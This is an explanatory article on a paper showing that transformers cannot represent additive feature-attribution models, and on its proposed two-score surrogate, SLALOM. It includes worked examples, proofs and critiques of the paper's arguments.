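# Gjergji Kasneci and co-authors on why transformers resist additive feature explanations

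## Additive explanations and the attention mechanism

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a score for its part in the result. For text, the features are usually tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* (2025), Tobias Leemann, Alina Fastowski, Felix Pfeiffer and Gjergji Kasneci argue that explanations with one score per token are poorly suited to transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Popular attribution methods assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the scores add up to the output. Leemann et al. prove that a simplified transformer cannot compute such a sum, and they propose an alternative, SLALOM, which gives each token two scores.

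The group posted the preprint in May 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the journal version in 2025. Leemann, the first author, did his doctoral research under Kasneci at the University of Tübingen, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) page *Tobias Leemann*. Kasneci, the last author, has been Professor of Responsible Data Science at TUM since 2023 and lists transparency, robustness, bias and fairness in machine learning as his subjects on TUM's page *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*. In *LICON* (2016), he and Thomas Gottron had proposed a linear weighting scheme for explaining the contribution of input variables in deep neural networks.

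### Additive models

Suppose a classifier reads film reviews and gives each one a probability of being positive. The quantity to explain is the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". Log odds of zero mean an even chance. Log odds are easier to add up than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit.

An additive model computes the log odds of a text t with tokens t₁ to tₙ as

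F(t) = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ),

where b is a constant and w gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight. Take b = 0.2 and the three-word review "slow but perfect", with weights of −1.0 for "slow", 0 for "but" and 1.5 for "perfect". The log odds come to 0.2 − 1.0 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.7, or a probability of about 67%. Without "slow" they rise to 1.7 (85%), and without "perfect" they fall to −0.8 (31%). Anyone who knows the weights can work out the output for any other text made of these words, which is why people count additive models as interpretable.

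A more flexible version lets the weight depend on the position, so that "perfect" can count for more at the end of a review than at the start. This is a generalized additive model, or GAM, with one weight for each token at each position. (Statisticians also use the name for models with interaction terms, but here it means only models without them.) Neither version lets one word change another's contribution. If "bad" lowers the log odds on its own, it lowers them by the same amount after "not".

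Real language models do not have this form, so an additive explanation of one is a surrogate model: a simple model that imitates the complicated one and whose parameters serve as the explanation. The explanation is also post-hoc, meaning that it comes after training and leaves the model as it was. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods shared one surrogate,

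g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

in which zᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, and φᵢ is the feature's score. The methods differ in how they arrive at the scores.

### LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which uses regression to produce an additive explanation of one prediction of any classifier, without access to the classifier's internals. For a text, LIME makes many copies of the input, deletes a random set of words from each and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear surrogate to the results by least squares, with the presence or absence of each word as the inputs. Copies closer to the original count for more, and a copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls off. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of words and leaves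 the rest without a score. Ribeiro and colleagues explained class probabilities, but the procedure also works on log odds.

One of their examples shows what people want from such a list. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not. The explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

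SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The players are now features. For feature i, one takes every subset S of the other features and measures how much the output changes when i joins S. The score is a weighted average of these changes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

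The factorials come from adding the features one at a time in random order; each weight is the probability that exactly the features in S are added before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive explanations, only these scores meet all three of the following conditions: the scores sum to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

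A two-word text illustrates the averaging. Suppose a classifier gives log odds of 0 to an empty text, −0.5 to "not", −1.5 to "bad" and +1.0 to "not bad". "Not" changes the output by −0.5 when it comes first and by +2.5 when it joins "bad", so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.0. "Bad" changes the output by −1.5 when it comes first and by +1.5 when it joins "not", so its Shapley value is 0. The two scores sum to the correct total of 1.0, but "bad" gets a score of zero even though the output depends on it.

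With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, far too many to evaluate for a paragraph of text, so people estimate the scores. The usual estimator, Kernel SHAP, is also a regression on perturbed inputs. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style weighted least-squares regression gives the Shapley values when a particular formula replaces LIME's hand-picked weights.

Both methods must define what it means for a feature to be absent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. One can replace the feature with a fixed reference value, average over values drawn from a reference distribution, or average over values that are plausible given the features still present. These options generally give different answers when the features depend on one another. With text, one can also delete the word, which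 shortens the input. This isn't possible in a table with a fixed number of columns, and it matters here because the impossibility result concerns inputs of varying length.

### Scores as predictions

However the scores were produced, changing zᵢ from 1 to 0 lowers the surrogate g by φᵢ, no matter which other tokens the text contains. Removing tokens i and j together lowers g by φᵢ + φⱼ. A list with one score per token is therefore a set of predictions about how the model's output will change when someone deletes tokens.

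A token's leave-one-out score, f(x) − f(x without i), is the actual change in the model's output from deleting that token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the reference for judging other attributions. In an additive model, a token's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out score. In the "not bad" example, deleting "bad" lowers the log odds by 1.5, from 1.0 to −0.5, even though its Shapley value is zero. A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that a Shapley value is an average over contexts and was never meant to predict the change in a single one. But then it doesn't show what the word does in the text at hand, which is how most readers will interpret it.

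Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the best case for treating the scores as a surrogate. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all fit a linear model to the original one in some neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the distance between the original model and the best surrogate of the chosen kind. If the original model is itself of that kind, the distance is zero and the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that is accurate everywhere. An additive explanation of a transformer can therefore avoid this limit only if the transformer can itself be an additive model.

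One can write any function as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In "not bad", the interaction contributes 3.0, so each word receives 1.5, which for "bad" cancels its own −1.5. A GAM has no interactions, so its Shapley values are exactly its terms.

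Bordt and von Luxburg reject describing Shapley values as local function approximation, because the values do not depend on the function's behaviour near the input. Han and colleagues classify Kernel SHAP as local function approximation. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "local" means. When the features are tokens that are either present or absent, the "neighbourhood" is the set of texts one can make by deleting tokens, and both accounts lead to the same regression.

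### Fidelity and recovery

Fidelity is how closely an explanation predicts the model's output when the input changes. To measure it for text, one deletes some tokens and compares the surrogate's prediction with the model's new output, usually by mean squared error. Fidelity depends on how many tokens one deletes. Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for fidelity near the input, and warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even there.

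Recovery is a stricter test for models that belong to the surrogate's class. It requires the explanation to return the model's true parameters. Han and colleagues propose it as a sanity check for choosing among methods. In their experiment with a linear regression on life-expectancy data, LIME and Kernel SHAP returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value instead of the weight itself. This is harmless for tokens, because a present token has the value 1. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP recovers GAMs, even when the features depend on one another, if it sets the present features by intervention and averages over the others. When they ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on a GAM they had trained on census data, the scores fell almost exactly on the model's own curve.

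LIME and SHAP do well on additive models, but recovery also matters for models that are not additive. A researcher might train a classifier on patient records and read its explanations to find out which terms go with a diagnosis, using the classifier only to learn about the patients. The scores reveal the true weights only if the classifier learns the relation in the data and the explanation recovers what the classifier learned. The recovery theorems cover only the second step. If the relation in the records is additive but the classifier is of a type that cannot represent an additive function, even a perfect explanation of the classifier will give the wrong weights, and the researcher could not tell this from the scores.

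### One attention head

Whether transformers are of that type depends on how they combine tokens. A transformer first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Attention heads then pass information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made these heads the core of the architecture.

A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

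αᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreᵢₖ).

The attention weights are all positive and sum to one, however many tokens there are, so the head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors.

Suppose the values in the earlier example, "slow but perfect", are the single numbers −1.0, 0 and 1.5. If the scores are 1, 0 and 1, the softmax weights are about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the output is 0.21. If "slow" is deleted, the two remaining weights must still sum to one, so "but" rises to 0.27 and "perfect" to 0.73, and the output becomes 1.10. About half of this rise comes from losing the negative word. The other half comes from the extra weight on "perfect", whose score and value have not changed, and this second effect does not exist in an additive model.

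The example also shows why attention weights alone make a poor explanation. "Slow" and "perfect" have equal weights but opposite effects, because their values differ. You and colleagues likewise criticize methods that trace attention weights through the network but ignore the values.

A full transformer runs several attention heads side by side in each layer. It adds their combined output to the vector already at each position, then passes the sum through a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It repeats these steps over many layers. For classification, a final linear step turns the vector at one chosen position into the log odds.

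The position the classifier reads depends on the type of model. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can draw on every other. BERT puts a special start token before each text, and the classifier reads the vector at that token, which by the last layer contains information from the whole input. In a decoder such as GPT-2, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their softmax weights are zero. A classifier built on GPT-2 normally reads the vector at the last token, the only one with access to the full text. The first token can draw only on itself, so its weight on itself is one in every layer.

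Attention alone ignores word order, because a weighted average is the same whatever the order of its terms. Without position information, an encoder could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Transformers therefore usually add a position embedding, a vector that depends only on the token's position, to each token's vector. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of different lengths and found that learned position embeddings worked almost equally well; BERT and GPT-2 use learned ones. Position embeddings also let a network distinguish a text that repeats one word three times from one that repeats it ten times, because the copies no longer have identical vectors.

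## The proof that transformers cannot add, and its conditions

The impossibility proof concerns a simplified transformer without position embeddings and requires only texts that repeat a single word. Leemann and colleagues keep the rest of the standard design, including the softmax and the feed-forward network. They treat BERT's start token as an ordinary token, so a text does not have to contain it.

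### The proof

According to their Proposition 4.1, no choice of parameters makes this one-layer transformer, encoder or decoder, equal to a GAM on all texts of one to C tokens, where C is at least two. The proposition assumes that the GAM gives some token τ a non-zero weight wⱼ(τ) at some position j after the first, which excludes only constant functions and functions of the first token alone. The result also covers the simple additive model, which is a GAM with the same weights at every position.

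The proof is by contradiction:

1. The output of a one-layer transformer depends on two vectors: the embedding at the position the classifier reads, and the attention output at that position. Everything after that is a fixed function g of the two.
2. Take a text of k copies of τ. Every position has the same embedding, so the first vector is the embedding of τ for every k.
3. All the copies have the same key and so get the same score s. The softmax gives each of them the weight exp(s) / (k · exp(s)) = 1/k.
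4. All the copies also have the same value vector v. The attention output is k · (1/k) · v = v, again for every k.
5. The output of g therefore cannot depend on k. But the GAM's output changes by wⱼ(τ) when the text grows from j − 1 copies to j, so the two cannot be equal.

The argument works for any g, so a bigger feed-forward network would not help. Extra heads do not help either, because each returns its own value vector for τ regardless of k. Corollary 4.3 extends the result to several layers by induction. If the vectors entering a layer are identical across positions and text lengths, so are the vectors leaving it. In a decoder, position i averages over only i tokens, each with weight 1/i, but the average of identical vectors is still that same vector. After any number of layers, the classifier receives the same vector for one copy of τ as for thirty.

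The problem extends beyond texts that repeat a single word. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that an attention layer without position embeddings gives the same output for any text and for that text written twice, because duplicating all the terms leaves an average unchanged. In an additive model, the sum of the weights would double. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Transformers need glasses!* for any number of layers, provided that every token can attend to every other. Such a network retains only the proportions of the tokens, so it cannot distinguish "10" from "1100".

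### An example from BERT

Leemann and colleagues also give a counterexample from a trained four-layer BERT, which does have position embeddings and a start token. They fit a GAM to its rounded log odds one text at a time. With b = 0, the weights follow directly:

| Text | BERT's log odds | GAM |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | w₁(perfect) = 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | w₂(perfect) = 0 |
| worst | −2.6 | w₁(worst) = −2.6 |
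| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 + 0 = −2.6 |

Fitting the first three texts fixes the GAM's prediction for the fourth, which is wrong by 2.6. A different b would change the first-position weights but not this prediction. (The paper's table shows 2.6 instead of −2.6 because it adds the weights for "perfect worst".) BERT's output is close to −0.05, the average of 2.5 and −2.6. On these four texts, at least, BERT behaves as the simplified model must.

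### Texts of fixed length

The proof has to compare texts of different lengths, because a transformer can add when the length n is fixed. The following construction, which is not in the paper, shows how. All the queries are zero, so every token gets the attention weight 1/n, and each token's value is its additive weight. The head therefore outputs the mean of the additive weights. Since n is a known constant, the last linear step can multiply this mean by n and add b.

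In the earlier example, "slow but perfect" had weights of −1.0, 0 and 1.5, with b = 0.2. Their mean is 0.167, and 3 × 0.167 + 0.2 = 0.7, the additive model's output. If "slow" is deleted, the mean of the other two weights is 0.75 and the network returns 3 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 2.45, when the correct answer is 1.7. If "slow" is instead replaced with a mask token whose weight is zero, the text still has three tokens, so the mean is 0.5 and the network returns 1.7.

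LIME and SHAP can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a mask token. Masking keeps all the altered copies of a text the same length, and the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer being exactly additive on them. Experiments would have to show whether a trained model comes close to this.

A very small transformer can learn to add when its input length is fixed. To illustrate attribution methods, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, trained a transformer to compute a + b or a − b. It had one layer, one head, learned position embeddings and only 760 parameters. Its inputs always had three tokens: a number from −9 to 9, a sign and another number. They also trained it to accept a mask token in place of any of the three. The error was close to zero even on pairs of numbers that were not in the training data, which suggests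 that the model did not just memorize answers to the 722 possible inputs. The task is additive when the sign is fixed at plus, but the whole task isn't, because the sign reverses the effect of the second number. The model does not contradict Proposition 4.1, because its inputs never change in length.

### Start tokens and position embeddings

Real classifiers receive texts of many lengths, but they also have the two features that the proof leaves out. A start token that is always present is enough to break the argument. Give it an additive weight of zero, and add a second coordinate to the value vectors that is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. Equal attention over the n + 1 tokens now produces two numbers:

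m = (w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ)) / (n + 1) and u = 1 / (n + 1).

The ratio m/u is the sum of the weights. For "slow but perfect", m is 0.125 and u is 0.25, which gives 0.5. Without "slow", m is 0.5 and u is 0.333, which gives 1.5. Adding b to these ratios gives the correct values, 0.7 and 1.7. With k copies of one word, m is kw/(k + 1), so the attention output does depend on k.

This derivation isn't in the paper either, but work on counting uses the same mechanism. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses equal attention and a start token to compute a count divided by i + 1, as a building block for transformers that evaluate logical formulas with counting. Trained networks also learn the mechanism. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) reports that the attention weight on the start token became a proxy for the count. In *Contextual Counting* (2024), a model without position embeddings split its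 attention between the start token and the tokens to be counted, and the split depended on the count.

Position embeddings can also supply the input length n. If one coordinate is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, equal attention over all n tokens returns 1/n. GPT-2 can get n more directly, because its classifier reads the last token, whose position embedding identifies n. Proposition 4.1 therefore doesn't cover BERT or GPT-2 as people use them. Extending it to them would require showing that the feed-forward network cannot use this information.

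### Inverting the softmax

Leemann and colleagues accept that position embeddings could in theory let the network distinguish text lengths, but argue that to represent an additive model, it would have to undo the softmax's division for every possible text. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁵⁸⁴ possible texts. Learning theory limits how many input-output pairs a two-layer network can represent, and for a feed-forward network of BERT's size the limit is in the tens of millions. The researchers conclude that the network cannot undo the division in realistic settings and that position embeddings can be neglected.

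This argument does not work as it stands. The limit applies to arbitrary input-output pairs, which the network must in effect memorize. It does not restrict how many inputs a network can handle when the outputs follow a rule. For example, a straight line has two parameters and gives the right answer for infinitely many inputs. Here the feed-forward network receives two numbers, m and u, and has to divide one by the other, whatever the text was.

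Yehudai and colleagues study a closely related task, in which a transformer must report how often the last token occurs in a text. In one of their constructions, attention produces the reciprocal of the count and the feed-forward network has to invert it. They prove that this division requires the network's width to grow in proportion to the maximum length of the text, and that such a width is sufficient.

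For the additive model, one can write down the network explicitly. For each length k from 2 to C, use a pair of hidden units that compute

max(0, m + c(θₖ − u)) − max(0, c(θₖ − u)),

where θₖ is halfway between 1/k and 1/(k + 1) and c is a large constant. The result is m if the text has at least k tokens, and 0 if it has fewer. Adding all these terms to 2m gives (n + 1)m, which is exactly the sum of the weights. This takes about 2C units. For texts of up to 1,024 tokens that is about 2,048, and BERT has 3,072 in each layer. (The calculation ignores normalization layers, as the proof does.)

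The weak point is precision, because 1/1,024 and 1/1,025 differ by about one millionth, so c has to be in the millions and rounding errors could easily hide the difference. Training is unlikely to produce such weights. Leemann and colleagues' objection is much more convincing as a claim about what transformers learn than about what they can represent.

Other theoretical results support this weaker claim. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the worst counting error of a transformer with bounded weights eventually grows in proportion to the length of the text. Barbero and colleagues compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. In a decoder whose position information fades with distance, the two final vectors get closer as the text gets longer, until finite precision makes them identical. An additive model's output must change by the same amount with every copy, regardless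 of text length, so such a decoder cannot match one at every length. This result requires the fading assumption, which GPT-2's learned position embeddings need not satisfy.

Some difficulties with counting don't carry over to additive models. Much of the analysis by Yehudai and colleagues concerns vocabularies with more tokens than the network's vectors have dimensions, which leaves no room for a separate count of each token. An additive model needs only one running total, because its weights are fixed in advance. Text length remains the main obstacle, and experiments by Yehudai's team suggest it is a serious one. They trained transformers to count in texts of 50 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 400. The error rose steeply as soon as the length exceeded 50.

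There is also some direct evidence that the softmax is the cause. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard encoder reached about 25% to 32% accuracy on a counting task in eight test settings. A variant without the softmax and layer normalization reached 100% in all of them. The paper attributes the failure to the requirement that attention weights sum to one, but removing both components at once leaves some doubt about which one mattered.

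### What trained transformers learn

To find out what transformers learn from additive data, Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with known weights. "The", "we", "movie" and "watch" had a weight of zero and made up two thirds of all words. "Good", "best" and "perfect" had weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5, and "ok", "bad" and "worst" had the corresponding negative weights. Text lengths followed a binomial distribution with 30 trials and a probability of 0.5, for an average of 15 words. For each text, they added up the weights to get the log odds of a positive label, converted these to a probability and used it to draw a positive or negative label at random.

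They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these data for five epochs of 5,000 texts, with position embeddings in place, and gave BERT its start token. Then they tested the models on "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on, where the true log odds rise by 1.5 with each word. The transformers' output stayed almost constant, and adding layers made no difference. Ordinary fully connected networks with ReLU units followed the rise, with some error.

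The flat curves match the theorem's prediction for the simplified model, but the test texts were very unlike the training texts. Training texts contained "perfect" 0.75 times on average. The chance that a random text contained only that word was about three in a billion, and only about one text in 6,000 had five words or fewer. The true log odds of the training texts had a standard deviation of about 2.4, whereas ten copies of "perfect" have log odds of 15.

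The labels were also uninformative at this end of the scale. Four copies of "perfect" already have log odds of 6, at which only one label in 400 is negative, so scoring four copies and thirty equally high would barely increase a model's training loss. The ReLU networks had no better information, but they are piecewise linear and tend to continue in a straight line outside their training data, which happened to be correct here.

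So the experiment shows what these transformers learned from ordinary samples and how they extrapolate, but not that they were unable to represent the sum. For inputs of at most 30 words, the construction above needs only about 60 hidden units and constants in the thousands. A sharper test would include long runs of a single word in the models' training data and train them to predict the log odds instead of random labels.

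What models learn matters more for explanations, though, and the group's test with SHAP shows why. They computed SHAP scores for the same repeated-"perfect" texts, where the correct score for each word is 1.5 at every length. The scores were approximately right for a fully connected network with 400 hidden units, but for BERT and GPT-2 they were too high on short texts and too low on long ones.

This pattern follows from the flat output, because SHAP splits the output equally among identical words when the model ignores their order. If the output is always 2.5 and the empty text scores zero, a single "perfect" gets 2.5, two get 1.25 each and ten get 0.25 each. These scores describe the classifier correctly, but the classifier did not learn the additive rule. Someone who used the scores to study the data, like the researcher with the patient records, would wrongly conclude that the same word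 matters less in longer texts.

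## SLALOM, a surrogate with two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM). It gives the same output for one copy of "perfect" as for ten, much as their trained transformers did. They set four requirements for it: interpretability, learnability (transformers can easily represent it), recovery and efficiency.

### Value and importance

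SLALOM gives each token τ in the vocabulary a value score v(τ) and an importance score s(τ). The log odds of a text t are

F(t) = α₁v(t₁) + … + αₙv(tₙ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

SLALOM is a simplified attention head. Its values are single numbers instead of vectors, and a token has the same importance score whichever position the head is computing. The earlier attention calculation for "slow but perfect" was a SLALOM, with values of −1.0, 0 and 1.5 and importances of 1, 0 and 1.

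A token's value score is the output for a text containing only that token, because its weight is then one. The importance score determines how much weight this value gets relative to the values of other tokens. A token whose importance score is 1 higher than another's gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much weight, whatever else is in the text.

Only the differences between importance scores matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every softmax weight unchanged. To make the scores unique, Leemann and colleagues fix their sum at a constant such as 0 or 1. With a sum of zero, the importances in the example become 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. SLALOM doesn't need a separate constant term, because adding b to every value score adds b to the output. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, SLALOM therefore has 2|V| − 1 free parameters. For tasks with more than two classes, each token has one importance score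 and a separate value score for each class.

### A transformer that computes SLALOM exactly

Proposition 5.1 in the paper states that a transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly if its vectors have at least three dimensions. The proof writes down the weights:

1. The embedding of each token τ is (s(τ), v(τ), 0, …, 0).
2. Every token has the same query, (1, 0, …, 0), and uses its embedding as its key. The dot product of any query with the key of token j is then s(tⱼ), and the softmax turns these scores into the weights αⱼ.
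3. The value matrix copies v(τ) into the third coordinate, so the third coordinate of the attention output is F(t).
4. The transformer adds this output to the embedding at the position the classifier reads. The embedding has a zero in the third coordinate, so F(t) survives intact. The feed-forward network passes it on and the final linear step reads it out.

Any other heads and layers can contribute zero. (The printed proof swaps the queries and keys, which would give every token the same weight. It also leaves out the division by the square root of the vectors' length, but a larger query makes up for that.)

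To represent SLALOM, the layers after the attention head don't have to undo the softmax's division, as they did for an additive model, and the same weights work for texts of any length. A start token like BERT's would be included in the average, but a very low importance score makes its weight negligible.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, which is weaker than learnability in the ordinary sense. It doesn't show that training finds those weights or that a trained transformer, which can compute many other functions, will behave like a SLALOM.

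### Recovering the scores

If a model is a SLALOM with unknown scores, 2|V| − 1 queries are enough to find all of them. The first |V| queries are single tokens, and each returns that token's value score. The remaining |V| − 1 are pairs, each combining a reference token θ with one other token τ. The output for a pair is a weighted average of two values that are already known, so the weight on τ is

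g = (F([τ, θ]) − v(θ)) / (v(τ) − v(θ)),

and the difference in importance is s(τ) − s(θ) = log(g / (1 − g)). The paper prints log(1/g − 1), which has the opposite sign. If τ and θ have the same value, their average is the same for any weights and the pair reveals nothing, so the procedure uses a second reference token with a different value. Such a token exists unless the SLALOM is constant. The condition on the sum of the importances then fixes their level.

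SLALOM can fit the BERT outputs that contradicted the GAM, which were 2.5 for "perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". The weight on "worst" in "worst perfect" is (0.0 − 2.5) / (−2.6 − 2.5) = 0.490, so s("worst") − s("perfect") = log(0.490 / 0.510) ≈ −0.04, which means the two words are almost equally important. The fitted model predicts 2.5 for "perfect perfect" and −2.6 for "worst worst", and BERT's outputs were 2.5 and −2.5.

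A text with 200 distinct tokens requires 399 queries. Leemann and colleagues compare this with the exponentially many subsets that exact Shapley values require, but the comparison is uneven because SLALOM's procedure assumes that the model is a SLALOM, while the exact Shapley computation makes no assumption about the model. If one assumes that the model is additive, |V| + 1 queries are enough to compute Shapley values.

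The formula is also fragile when the model only approximates a SLALOM. If two tokens have values of 1.0 and 1.2, an error of 0.05 in the output for the pair changes g by 0.25. If the output for the pair lies outside the range between the two values, g is negative or greater than one, and the logarithm doesn't exist. Leemann and colleagues found the direct solution numerically unstable and used fitting instead.

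### Two fitting routines

SLALOM-eff is the faster of their two routines. It draws 5,000 random two-token sequences from the distinct tokens of the text and runs the model once on each. The value and importance scores start at zero. Gradient descent then adjusts them, using small batches of sequences, to reduce the mean squared error between the surrogate's output and the model's. Finally, the routine subtracts the mean from the importance scores. In a text with 200 distinct tokens, each token appears about 50 times in the sample, so a single odd output distorts the scores less than in the direct solution. However, the sequences are very unlike real text, so a surrogate that fits them well may not fit a whole review.

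SLALOM-fidel stays closer to the original input, deleting up to five tokens at a time. It fits the scores to the model's outputs by alternating least squares, solving for one set of scores while holding the other fixed. With the importances fixed, SLALOM's output is linear in the values, so ordinary least squares can find them. With the values fixed, multiplying both sides of the formula by the softmax's denominator makes it linear in exp(s).

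In Han and colleagues' terms, SLALOM-eff and SLALOM-fidel fit the same kind of surrogate in different neighbourhoods. The choice of routine also affects what the scores mean, because SLALOM-eff's value score stays close to the model's output for the token almost on its own, while SLALOM-fidel runs the model on such short texts only if the original is short.

There is a further difficulty with SLALOM-fidel that the paper does not discuss. In a SLALOM, deleting token i lowers the output by

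αᵢ(vᵢ − F) / (1 − αᵢ).

In a text of 200 tokens, most weights are around 0.005, so the denominator is close to one. Deleting a token with weight 0.005 and a value 4 above the text's output lowers the output by 0.0201, while deleting one with weight 0.01 and a value 2 above the output lowers it by 0.0202. Deleting a few tokens thus reveals the product αᵢ(vᵢ − F) but hardly anything about its two factors. SLALOM-fidel can predict the effect of such deletions well and still split the effect between value and importance almost arbitrarily. For long texts, its predictions are therefore more trustworthy than its individual scores.

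### From two scores to one

Many applications need a single ranking of tokens. To get one, Leemann and colleagues give each token a presence λᵢ between 0 and 1 and multiply its exp(s) by λᵢ in both the numerator and the denominator of SLALOM's formula. Setting λᵢ to zero has the same effect as deleting the token. The derivative of the output with respect to λᵢ, with all tokens fully present, is

αᵢ(vᵢ − F).

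They derive this expression correctly, but then state that it is proportional to v(tᵢ)·exp(s(tᵢ)). They call this product the linearized SLALOM score and use it to rank tokens. The two are proportional only if F is zero. Otherwise the derivative contains the extra term −αᵢF, which varies by token because αᵢ does.

A two-token example, which is not in the paper, shows that the rankings can be opposite. If the values are 3 and 2 and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the output is 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1.

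| | Value | Weight | Value × weight | Derivative | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| Second token | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.09 | 3.0 |

Value times weight, which gives the same ranking as v·exp(s), gives the second token by far the highest score. But deleting that token raises the output from 2.1 to 3, so the token was lowering the output. Value times weight and a token's effect on the output have opposite signs whenever the token's value lies between zero and the output of the whole text, as with a mildly positive word in a very positive review.

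The products αᵢvᵢ are still useful for breaking the output down into one part per token, because they add up to F. They don't measure how the output would change without a token. For that, one can rank tokens by exp(s)·(v − F), which takes no extra work because F is already known.

One can also estimate Shapley values from a fitted SLALOM by sampling, as the paper recommends. The calculation needs an output for the empty text, which SLALOM doesn't define because there is nothing to average.

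### Negation and word order

A SLALOM's output for a text is a weighted average of its tokens' value scores, so it can't go below the lowest of them or above the highest. Suppose a classifier gives "not" log odds of −0.5, "good" 2 and "not good" −1.5. No SLALOM fits all three, because even if "not" has a much higher importance than "good", the output for the pair only approaches −0.5. A SLALOM can't model intensifiers for the same reason, since "very good" can't score higher than "good" unless "very" does so by itself.

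An additive model with a free constant can fit these three outputs, with b = 3, w("not") = −3.5 and w("good") = −1, but it gives "good" a negative weight, which would mislead readers. In SLALOM, tokens affect one another only by sharing a fixed total weight, so one token can reduce another's effect but can't reverse it the way negation does.

SLALOM also ignores word order, which may matter less for sentiment classifiers than one would expect. In English, "not" has to come before "bad" to reverse its meaning, but *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) found BERT and DistilBERT largely insensitive to the order of the two words. Both models failed on simple reviews with phrases such as "not gonna lie" added to the end, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie", which is still positive. An explanation that ignores order can reasonably describe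 a model that also ignores it, but would be a poor fit for a task in which the model has to know who did what to whom.

Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences. Sarpong and Commey describe the neglect of such compositional structure as the main difficulty with token-level attribution for language, and suggest hierarchical methods and feature-interaction scores to address it. Leemann and colleagues also advise against using SLALOM for models that capture a linear relationship, and recommend it only for models with attention-like non-linearities.

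### Tests on synthetic data

In the first test, the researchers fitted a linear model, a GAM and a SLALOM to the outputs of each transformer they had trained on additive data. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, for some of these transformers.

| Model | Layers | Linear | GAM | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 28.4 | 48.3 | 9.9 |
| BERT | 12 | 44.6 | 51.4 | 18.8 |
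| DistilBERT | 2 | 32.6 | 53.9 | 16.8 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 50.8 | 71.6 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 24.8 | 54.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 25.7 | 54.4 | 20.3 |

SLALOM had the lowest error in all twelve configurations they tried. Its error was 53% to 72% lower than the linear model's for BERT, but only 11% to 34% lower for GPT-2. For two-layer GPT-2, the difference of 2.6 is smaller than the reported uncertainty of the linear model's error, 3.1.

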